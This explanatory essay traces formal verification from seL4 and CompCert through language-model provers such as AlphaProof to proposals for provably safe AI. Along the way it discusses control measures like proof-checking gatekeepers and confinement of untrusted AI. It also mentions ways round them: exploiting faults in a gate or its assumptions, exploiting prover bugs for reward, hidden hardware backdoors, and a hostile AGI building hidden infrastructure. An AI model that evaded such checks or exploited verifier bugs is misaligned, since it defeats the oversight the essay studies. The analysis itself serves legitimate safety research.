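Lower speed is one way a verified system might fall behind, and the slowdowns in these projects were small. Code compiled by CompCert ran on average 12 percent slower than code compiled by GCC, a standard compiler, at the higher of the two optimisation settings Leroy tried. In a test of passing messages between programs, seL4 took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a rival system with hand-tuned assembly code. The proof did not yet cover the fast seL4 code in 2009, but *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later reported its verification.

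Verifying changes to seL4 took far more work than programming them. When the team added a simple request that combined several existing ones, the programming took a day and the proof took up to a week. A group of larger features took several person-months to design and program, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The most disproportionate case was a new kind of single-use permission for replying to a message, which changed less than 5 percent of the code but broke many existing invariants. Repairing the proof took about a person-year.

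Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had predicted this difficulty in 1979. They wrote, in a passage Donaldson quotes, that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification", because real programs keep changing and a modified program may be as hard to verify as the original. More automated tools had a similar problem. Donaldson reports that engineers at Amazon's cloud division saw proofs of production code fail after small, seemingly unrelated edits, which sometimes delayed releases. Verification saves some later work, because verified code has no implementation bugs to fix, but a developer racing to add features would still lose time.

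Most of this delay comes from the labour of proof, which recurs over the life of the product. If a machine could repair a broken proof overnight, a verified system could change almost as quickly as an unverified one, although it might still run a little slower. Reducing the labour of proof therefore weakens both the objection about labour and the objection about falling behind.

### What money could not buy

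The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, a sixtieth of the time spent on the proof. The designers could write it because they could decide what each request should do. Nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, so even a developer who could get proofs instantly and for free would have no statement to prove.

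Christiano thought in 2018 that this looked at first like a fatal problem for verification. He suggested training a slow but trustworthy model of a human overseer, then using its judgments as the specification for a faster system. One critic replied that a guarantee covering every situation would require consulting such a specification far more often than training does, and that someone would still have to extend it to every possible input. Verification would again take a lot of work, but most of it would be judging behaviour, which a better theorem prover does not make easier. Christiano considered none of his ideas for finding specifications satisfactory alone, though he hoped they might help in combination with other methods.

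The objection about learned systems applies even to properties that someone can state precisely. seL4's developers knew why each part of their code worked, and their proofs followed those reasons. They also designed the microkernel to be easy to reason about, for example by keeping interrupts off most of the time so that fewer things could happen during an operation. A neural network gets its behaviour from a vast collection of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody chose those numbers for reasons that could serve as steps in a proof. The program that runs the network may be short and easy to verify, but the theorem would only establish that it does the arithmetic correctly. Christiano hoped that developers could train networks to be easier to verify, at least for simple properties, but this requires progress on the networks themselves.

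### Where proof was worth the price

Defenders of verification could reply that its price should be compared with the price of failure. For a buyer who cares only about expected cost, a proof is worthwhile when:

```
reduction in probability of failure × cost of failure > cost of proof
```

If a proof costs $5 million and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, it pays for itself only if that failure would cost more than $5 billion. Kleppmann argues that most software isn't worth verifying by this measure, because its bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Proofs are more likely to be worth the money for aircraft and medical devices, and they would easily be worth it for an AI that could cause a catastrophe, if they reduced the danger.

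Some industries already paid heavily for assurance. Klein and colleagues compared their proof with a high level of certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. They estimated that certification cost $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4, while their research group, Trustworthy Systems, gives $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. Even at the lower figure, 20 person-years of proof would be cheaper than certification if a person-year cost less than $435,000, but a buyer would save that money only if regulators accepted the proof instead.

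CompCert had a similar advantage in safety-critical software. Leroy reports that some developers there switched off all compiler optimisations and checked the resulting instructions by hand. CompCert's output ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. It was slower than the output of the compilers most programmers used, but faster than the unoptimised code these developers were using to meet strict safety requirements.

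AI developers faced no such requirements, and the expected-cost argument does not by itself give them a reason to pay for proofs. Kleppmann notes that users bear much of the cost of software bugs, while the developer would pay for the proof. Other people would bear nearly all of the loss from a catastrophic AI failure. Regulation could make every developer pay for proofs, but Christiano expected this to be difficult within one country and harder between countries, since a country that slowed its AI industry could be overtaken by a less cautious one.

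Verifying only a small part of the system would take less work. Microkernels already keep the code that everything else must trust as small as possible. Later work on seL4 includes a proof that it enforces access permissions correctly, so people could use it to confine an untrusted program, including an AI. Confining an AI this way requires neither a specification of good behaviour nor any understanding of a neural network. However, it would not stop the AI from giving harmful advice through a channel it had permission to use.

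## 2020–2024: language models learn to prove, up to AlphaProof

Much of the work in a formal proof is finding the next step, and language models are good at suggesting what comes next in a text. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained one at OpenAI to suggest proof steps. Their system, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof assistant with a single rule. To prove a goal, you pick an earlier theorem and fill in its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal. The theorem's hypotheses, filled in the same way, become the new goals.

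Filling in the variables sometimes requires inventing an expression. For example, a Metamath proof that 3 + 2 = 5 uses the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching the conclusion to the goal makes A equal to 3 + 2 and C equal to 5, but nothing in the goal determines B. A good choice is 4 + 1. The library defines 5 as 4 + 1, so only 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 is left to prove. Older automated provers were weak at producing new expressions like this, and Polu and Sutskever thought a language model might do better.

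GPT-f keeps a list of open goals. It takes the most promising one, samples 32 possible steps from the model and discards those that break Metamath's rule. The remaining steps produce new goals, which it adds to the list. At first, the program ranked goals by the probability the model assigned to the steps leading to them. Later, the researchers also trained the model to estimate whether a goal was provable, using goals from earlier searches as examples.

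Metamath's main library contains about 38,000 theorems, and the researchers set aside about 1,000 at random for the final test. With 32 attempts at each, GPT-f proved 56.22 percent of them, compared with 21.16 percent for the best earlier system. It also found 23 proofs shorter than the existing ones, which the Metamath community accepted into the library. However, the test theorems came from the same library as the training theorems and could closely resemble them, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-f would do on unfamiliar problems.

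### The checker as a reward

Polu and Sutskever compared learning to prove theorems with learning to play Go, because in both cases a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. This is very useful for reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a score called a reward each time, and changes so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely. Training can take millions of attempts, far more than people could mark. Another AI could mark them, but the system might then learn to write arguments that merely look convincing.

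Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the usual, imperfect ways to grade proofs written in ordinary language. Researchers either compare the final answer with a known solution or use a system they can't fully trust to compare the steps with a reference proof. A proof assistant needs neither a human judge nor a reference proof, so it can also check proofs of statements that nobody has proved before. But during training, a proof that exploits a bug in the proof assistant would earn the same reward as a sound one.

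A program that learns Go by playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover given a statement far beyond its ability fails every time and has no successful attempt to learn from. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) used a large set of statements of varied difficulty in place of an opponent. The model tried to prove the statements in Lean, was trained on the proofs that Lean accepted, and then tried again. Training on proofs of easy statements helps the model prove harder ones. This cycle, known as expert iteration, doesn't require anyone to supply proofs of the new statements.

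To test the idea, they generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones in increasingly complicated ways. A model that kept searching without retraining never proved an inequality at the hardest level. With expert iteration, the model proved six of the 800 at that level, although nobody had given it a proof of one that hard. The gain was small, but it shows that the model learned something that extra searching did not provide.

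Their main test was miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 mathematics problems, mostly from high-school contests, that people have translated into formal languages, with half reserved for final testing. The model proved 34.5 percent of the test half with eight attempts per problem, compared with 29.2 percent for the best earlier model, and 36.6 percent with 64 attempts. The researchers found that it could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, and they considered it very far from competing with the brightest students.

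They had written 327 of the training statements by hand. Writing statements is much quicker than writing proofs, but doing it by hand still limits how many problems a model can train on, so they suggested using machine translation to get more.

### Translating mathematics by machine

Three months later, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, reported that existing language models could already do some of this translation, which researchers call autoformalization. They gave Codex, a language model trained largely on computer code, a few examples of problems with Isabelle translations, followed by a new problem. One of the new problems came from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. It asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987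 for every n. Codex produced this statement, shown here with standard symbols:

```
fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
assumes "∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
shows False
```

The translation correctly states the problem, with the function's existence as an assumption and a contradiction as the goal. Its accuracy surprised the researchers because Isabelle's largest collection of proofs made up at most 0.18 percent of Codex's training data, and almost nothing on the web pairs ordinary mathematics with Isabelle code.

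They then checked 150 translations by hand and found 38 perfect, or 25.3 percent. Isabelle can detect some failures, such as the syntax and type errors in 20 of the translations. It cannot detect a missing assumption, because the result is still a valid statement of a different problem. Missing or inconsistent assumptions affected 26 translations.

Even so, the translations were useful for training. Wu and colleagues had a prover attempt the translated statements and trained it on the proofs it found. This raised the best result on miniF2F to 35.2 percent, from the 29.6 percent that Polu and colleagues' model had achieved with a single attempt per problem. Machine translation has since extended to whole books. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports formalizing 806 results from a topology textbook, with proofs, in 24 days of active work.

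Ordinary mathematics can also guide the search for a proof. In the method of *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), a person or a language model first drafts a proof in ordinary language. A language model turns the draft into a formal sketch, which states the main steps without fully justifying them, and an automated prover tries to fill the gaps. One of the paper's examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. A good draft would complete the square:

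```
28a² − 10a + 1 = 28(a − 5/28)² + 3/28
```

The right side is always positive, so the claim follows. Choosing this step takes some insight, but automated provers handle algebra like the remaining steps well. The draft can contain errors and still be useful.

Other researchers improved the step-by-step search. LeanDojo (2023) added retrieval, looking up relevant theorems in the library before proposing a step. HyperTree Proof Search (2022) was designed for steps that split a goal into several parts, each needing its own proof. Hubert and colleagues list its result on the miniF2F test as 41.0 percent.

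### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combined expert iteration, tree search and autoformalization on a much larger scale. Its design follows AlphaZero, the company's earlier program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. Hubert and colleagues started with about 1 million problems in ordinary language. A version of Google's Gemini model translated each problem into Lean many times, to improve the chance of getting at least one version right, and produced about 80 million statements in total.

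Experts had written the first 2,500 or so translations by hand. To improve the translator, the researchers had it translate problems that already had a correct Lean version, then used a low-compute version of AlphaProof to try to prove each new translation equivalent to the existing one. They added the translations it proved equivalent to the training examples. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator's first attempt was correct for 60 percent of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, but for only a third of those in combinatorics, which is about counting and arrangements.

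The prover is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learned first from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in Mathlib's human-written proofs. Given a proof's remaining goals, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps are needed.

A search program uses these suggestions to build a tree. Each node is a state of the proof, and each branch is a tactic that leads to another state. In every round the program starts at the top and repeatedly follows the tactic with the highest score until it reaches a state it has not explored. It then asks the network for new tactics there. The score of tactic a in state s is:

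```
Q(s, a) + c(s) × π(a | s)^(1/τ) × √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)
```

Q(s, a) is near 1 if the proof looks nearly finished after the tactic, and falls towards 0 as the estimated number of remaining steps grows. N(s, a) counts how often the search has already followed this tactic, and N(s) is the total for all tactics in that state. The second term gives a bonus to tactics the search has rarely tried, and c(s) controls its size. π(a | s) is the probability the network assigned to the tactic. The researchers set τ to 200, which makes this probability almost irrelevant to the score, since even a tactic with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets more than 95 percent of the full bonus. The network guides the search mainly by selecting which tactics enter the tree and by estimating how far each state is from a finished proof.

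Some tactics, such as `And.intro`, split a goal into parts that must all be proved, so the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest. Each tactic reduces the reward by one point, but after a split only the longest branch counts. Splitting eight steps into four and four therefore earns a higher reward than splitting them into one and seven, which encourages the system to break problems into parts of similar difficulty.

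During the main training, a scheduler picked statements and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each one. AlphaProof searched until Lean accepted the result or the allotted computation ran out. The network then trained only on the successful proofs and disproofs and some steps from Mathlib. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the scheduler gave full priority to statements that AlphaProof had barely tried or could solve only some of the time, and a tenth of that priority to statements it kept failing to solve. The scheduler rarely chose a statement after AlphaProof had proved it twelve times in a row, and never chose one again after AlphaProof had disproved it.

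This arrangement makes wrong translations fairly harmless, because Lean checks each proof against the translated statement, whether or not it matches the original problem. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the translation leaves out the word "odd". The resulting statement is false, but AlphaProof can still practise on it by disproving it with 1 + 2 = 3, and Lean can check the disproof. If a mistake produces a true statement, AlphaProof can practise proving that instead.

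Some translation mistakes produce worthless exercises, such as statements with contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. AlphaProof can prove these quickly, and the scheduler soon moves on to other problems. But wrong translations are harmless only in training. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F before using it to measure progress, because some of its statements were false or had contradictory assumptions.

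AlphaProof's main training used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems used even more, about 100,000 TPU-days. AlphaProof learned to prove statements without much human labour, but Hubert and colleagues thought that training on this scale was probably beyond most academic groups.

### What an AlphaProof proof looks like

The supplement includes a short proof of a problem from the 2020 Olympiad. The numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and the task is to prove this:

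```
(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) × a^a × b^b × c^c × d^d < 1
```

AlphaProof's network first applied a theorem in Mathlib that compares two kinds of average, the weighted geometric mean and the weighted arithmetic mean. With a, b, c and d as both the numbers and their weights, the theorem shows that the product of the four powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d², which removes the awkward exponents. For the rest of the algebra, the network called `nlinarith`, a standard Lean tactic that tries to prove an inequality by combining known ones, and supplied several expressions as hints, including the cubes of a − b, b − c and c − d.

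Other proofs in the supplement fill most of a page with dense code and are very hard to follow. Some use `and` as a variable name. The reward favours proofs that Lean accepts and that use few tactics, but it does not measure clarity.

### Practising on a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further, in a process Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. It then writes variants of the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, producing hundreds of thousands of Lean statements per problem. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these statements and the target, using the same loop as before, and stops when it proves the target.

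The variants don't need to be faithful, for the same reason the translations didn't. The method also gives the system a curriculum for a problem it could otherwise learn nothing from.

Hubert and colleagues measured AlphaProof's success with different amounts of computation. Besides their corrected miniF2F, they used 258 past non-geometry Olympiad problems and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. Human experts had translated all of them.

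| Average computation per problem | miniF2F test | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof needed very little computation to solve nearly all of miniF2F, whereas Polu and colleagues' model had proved little more than a third of the uncorrected version. The Olympiad and Putnam problems were much harder. Increasing the computation 1,000-fold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points on the Olympiad problems and 17 on the Putnam problems. With the most computation, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

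### The 2024 Olympiad

The July 2024 Olympiad tested AlphaProof on new problems. DeepMind stopped the system's main training and fixed its settings before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, had indicated that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems, not translate them. Human contestants can also get the problems in their own languages, although translating a problem into Lean takes more work. The experts' first attempts to translate Problem 5 failed, and they did not succeed within the first day. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

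Four of the five problems require an answer, such as all the functions with some property, as well as a proof. The experts left the answers blank, and Gemini generated 500 guesses for each problem. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each guess. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong guesses for Problem 1 and 98 percent for Problem 2, but only 7 percent for Problem 6.

AlphaProof proved its three problems after two to three days of test-time training on each, including Problem 6, the hardest in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The judges gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving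 International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), this was at the top of the silver-medal range, one point below gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

AlphaProof reached a medal-level score with far more time than the human contestants had. They had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof spent days of large-scale computation on each problem it solved. Still, Gowers wrote that one of its non-obvious constructions was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art.

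Contest problems also come with a precise question and need only a fixed stock of concepts. Lean's Mathlib still lacked some of the geometry needed to state many Olympiad problems, so DeepMind used a separate system for those. Hubert and colleagues expected research mathematics to be considerably harder because it requires developing new concepts as well as solving problems. Engineers verifying software similarly have to work out the invariants themselves, as the seL4 team did.

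## 2023–2026: proposals to make AI safe by proof, and their critics

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) predicted in *Provably Safe Systems* that AI would soon make proofs easy enough to produce that people could use them to keep AI itself under control. At the time, language-model provers still failed on many school contest problems. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro is a researcher who had written about a similar approach in 2013. They wanted a defence against artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a human expert. They argued that even the most intelligent AGI could not prove a false statement, so people could use its machine-checked proofs without trusting the AGI.

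Tegmark and Omohundro divided making safe software into four jobs: discovering how to do a task, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. Machine learning had already overtaken people at the first job in areas such as translation. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Writing the code and proving it correct were the hard parts and took a great deal of labour, as seL4 had shown, so AI would have to do both quickly and at scale.

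Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI could yet verify software well enough for their plan, but they had several reasons for optimism. HyperTree Proof Search had proved 82.6 percent of the Metamath theorems in its test, and AI had already mastered enormous searches in chess and Go. Language models might also shrink the search by splitting a proof into shorter pieces. If each step offers two choices, a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, while two separate 20-step proofs have about 2.1 million between them. This requires first finding a good place to split the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro thought theorem proving was where other fields of AI had been around 2014, just before machine learning transformed them.

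### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan covers physical devices as well as software. It includes "provable contracts", secure hardware that lets a device act only after checking that the action meets a formal specification. They give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design program, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety. The chips that run AI would also run only programs that had such a proof.

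If no powerful chip will run a program without a proof, a developer gains nothing by skipping the proof, which directly answers the competitiveness objection. However, this only works if every maker of powerful chips complies, and Christiano expected that kind of coordination to be difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro thought a large expense was justified, and asked whether human survival was worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion in a world economy of $105 trillion.

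Tegmark and Omohundro expected most deployed AI systems to be ordinary code, because they thought neural networks were too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and AI would then turn what it had learned into code with a proof. The network might explain its own knowledge, as a physicist writes down a formula for falling objects, or other AI tools could extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. Nobody had done this for anything like a chatbot, so the plan depended on more than proofs becoming easy to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro also worried that only an AGI might be able to explain itself this well, and that by then it could be too late.

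Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems. It shows that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that satisfies them. They infer that if a computer system has no proof of safety, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a hostile AGI may find it. But if no proof exists, the theorem guarantees only that the axioms allow some situation in which the system fails, and that situation might never occur in reality. A proof might also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

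### World model, specification and verifier

Both men joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a broader proposal the following year. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the world.
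- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or some comparable assurance, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so it does not have to rule out harm completely. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
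|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: testing that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

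They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers know how much of the system they have not yet covered. At level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Level 9 includes formal proofs too long for a person to read.

The difficulty varies greatly between applications. For an AI that translates programs from C into Rust, the specification is that both versions behave the same way and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. But Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss an AI that diagnoses diseases, which would need a model of the human body. Nobody knows how to build some of the parts that the framework requires for such a guarantee.

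Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This avoids having to predict people exactly. However, a wider range leaves fewer actions that can be proved safe.

### A drone that needs a proof to fly

Suppose a delivery drone must stay out of a zone around an airport. An untrusted neural network plans its flights, and a small program called a gate sits between the network and the motors. The gate carries out a command only if it comes with a valid proof of safety. The specification is that the drone's distance from the zone always stays above zero, and the world model makes four assumptions:

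- The position sensor is wrong by at most 5 metres.
- Wind adds at most 3 metres per second to the drone's speed.
- The brakes reduce the drone's speed by at least 4 metres per second every second, whatever the wind.
- The drone can hold its position once it has stopped.

The sensor shows the zone 100 metres ahead, and the network asks to fly towards it at 10 metres per second for 5 seconds. The proof must cover the worst case:

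```
distance available = 100 − 5           = 95 m
distance flying    = (10 + 3) × 5      = 65 m
distance braking   = 13² / (2 × 4)     ≈ 21.1 m
total travelled    = 65 + 21.1         ≈ 86.1 m, less than 95 m
```

The gate accepts the command. If the command had been for 6 seconds, the worst case would be 99.1 metres, so no proof would be possible and the gate would brake instead. Braking is always safe under these assumptions, because the previous command was proved to leave enough room to stop. A cleverer or more dishonest network could not get a dangerous command accepted unless it found a fault in the gate or the assumptions.

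The assumptions are the weak point. If the wind added 6 metres per second, the drone could travel 112 metres and enter the zone, even though the gate had checked a correct proof. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring such assumptions during operation and switching to a backup when they fail. They also give a simple way to allow for error. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a system with a proof of safety for n steps should be safe with this probability:

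```
at least (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If the error rate is one in a million, the probability that 10,000 steps are all safe is at least 99 percent, but at one in 10,000 the guarantee falls to 37 percent. People have to estimate the error rate from experience, so the final guarantee is partly empirical.

### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that proofs apply to fully specified systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. In one of his examples, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the landing software for the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars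 missions. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none can guarantee that a car won't crash.

Omohundro replied in the comments that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they do not have to verify existing ones. He also argued that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday matter. Other readers pointed out that nobody can compute the behaviour of most everyday materials from those laws, and engineers rely on approximations for particular cases.

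Omohundro answered that a proof does not always require a simulation. His example was an ideal spring, on which a weight of mass m at distance x from its resting point feels a force of −kx. The total energy E never changes:

```
E = ½mv² + ½kx²,   so   |x| ≤ √(2E/k)   at all times
```

If a weight on a spring has a total energy of 2 joules and the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 20 centimetres from its resting point, however long it swings. One reader doubted that such a simple limit exists for a large neural network. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still confine them within limits and prove that they stay there.

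Dickson also argued that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He thought that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and Google researchers had produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson complained that Dalrymple and colleagues mention the problem of starting data only in a footnote and offer no solution. In it, they do suggest inferring the data from observations and allowing generously for uncertainty, but they don't explain how to do this for a human body.

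One commenter called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine could do this by comparing each order with a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no model of the body, but this would not stop someone from making a new pathogen not on the list. Tegmark and Omohundro, however, wanted AI to produce only biochemical designs that were provably safe for humans, and Dickson's argument is strong against that. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

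The same problem arises with software alone. Another reader noted that a program can carry a proof that it never writes outside its own memory, but that proving its ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database is much harder. The proof would have to cover the code of every system the program might contact.

Dickson conceded that AI would probably help with finding proofs. He doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications, since human experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science and an AGI would be only as good as an expert. He concluded that such help would come only with superintelligence, if at all, and that this would be too late. The comparison with human effort is weak, because a million copies of an expert-level AI could do a million hours of work every hour. His doubt about data is harder to answer,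 since more thinking does not replace laboratory measurements. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. But that prediction is about finding proofs, where Dickson had already conceded that AI would probably help.

Dickson's last argument is that users cannot easily tell whether a safety proof describes the system they are using. Even if someone proves that a DNA synthesiser is safe, the buyer's particular machine might contain a defect or a hidden backdoor. People who use a chatbot over the internet know even less about what is running at the other end. A proof would therefore need the support of continuous physical inspections, which Dickson did not expect AI companies to allow.

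Tegmark and Omohundro had anticipated some of this. They described an attack in which someone hides a tiny component in a chip, and a rare instruction gradually charges the component until it opens a backdoor. They hoped for hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but listed provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

In the comments, Omohundro said he aimed to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure from attack by AI. One reader replied that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. The outcome he hoped for required every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before then would be the most dangerous.

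### Safeguarded AI and its change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, ran a programme to turn guaranteed safe AI into working technology. Dalrymple (2024) set out the programme's original thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its outputs much as the gate checks the drone's commands. Nora Ammann puts the programme's budget at about £60 million in her profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

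The programme had three technical areas: the first would build languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs, the second would develop AI systems specialised in using them, and the third would apply the results. By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the second. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Even before the cancellation, he had thought he would probably reject every team that applied.

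Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Her revised thesis, Ammann (2026), published in May, moves the £18 million set aside for specialised AI into the tools. It also drops the effort to build agreement on gatekeepers, because Ammann considers timely international agreement less likely than before. The new goal is to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their signals over the internet.

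The programme has kept its technical method of combining models, specifications and independently checkable evidence, and its tools will still be open source. Their scope has grown from the control of physical systems to include software, computer hardware and scientific models. Physical systems are still a target, but a later one. For a neural network that helps run a power grid, Ammann suggests looking for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system runs. If the quantity starts below some threshold, and is above that threshold in every dangerous state, the system can never reach a dangerous state. AI can do the difficult search for such a function, and a small trusted program can check it.

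The advances behind the revision were mostly in general ability and software engineering. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can complete, based on the time people need for it. Ammann also cites an AI capabilities index from the research organisation Epoch AI, and an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. AlphaProof appears only in her list of further reading. These results support the decision not to train a specialised model, but they are indirect evidence about formal verification. The advances also increase the need for formal verification, since AI now writes software faster than people can review it.

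The revision offers mixed support for the 2023 proposal. ARIA found that AI was improving faster than it had planned for, which supports the expectation that proofs would become easy to produce. But the programme best placed to promote a worldwide requirement to use those proofs now thought such a requirement was less attainable, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depended on one too. A firewall does not need worldwide adoption because its owner benefits from installing it even if nobody else does.

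### Proof as oversight of an untrusted AI

Mike Dodds of Galois makes a narrower proposal that needs neither a model of the whole world nor a proof about the AI. He introduced his April 2026 lecture at the University of Washington, *What Happens to Software When Proof is Cheap?* (Dodds, 2026), with AI's recent successes in mathematics. An unsigned summary of his argument, *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), uses the example of a VPN, a program that encrypts internet traffic. Users cannot tell whether an AI-written VPN is secure by looking at it, as they could check the answer to a simple sum.

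Dodds would therefore have people accept the VPN only with a proof that it meets its specification, using proof as a method of oversight. This is the simplest form of outside checking, and much of Dickson's criticism does not apply to it because a program is already a system of symbols. Some still does, because the specification has to describe what attackers can do and the user has to know that her computer is running the verified program. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks developers who built only verified tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI.

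### Where an AI would have to reason about itself

None of these proposals requires an AI to prove that its own proof system is sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not directly apply to them. Dodds's proposal and Safeguarded AI rely on a trusted checker outside the AI.

Guaranteed safe AI comes closer to the old problem of how an AI can prove its successor safe. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all the relevant future effects of an AI, which would include any successor it builds. The verifier, rather than the original AI, has to reason about that successor. People can give the verifier stronger axioms than either AI uses, so Löb's theorem need not stop it from verifying them.

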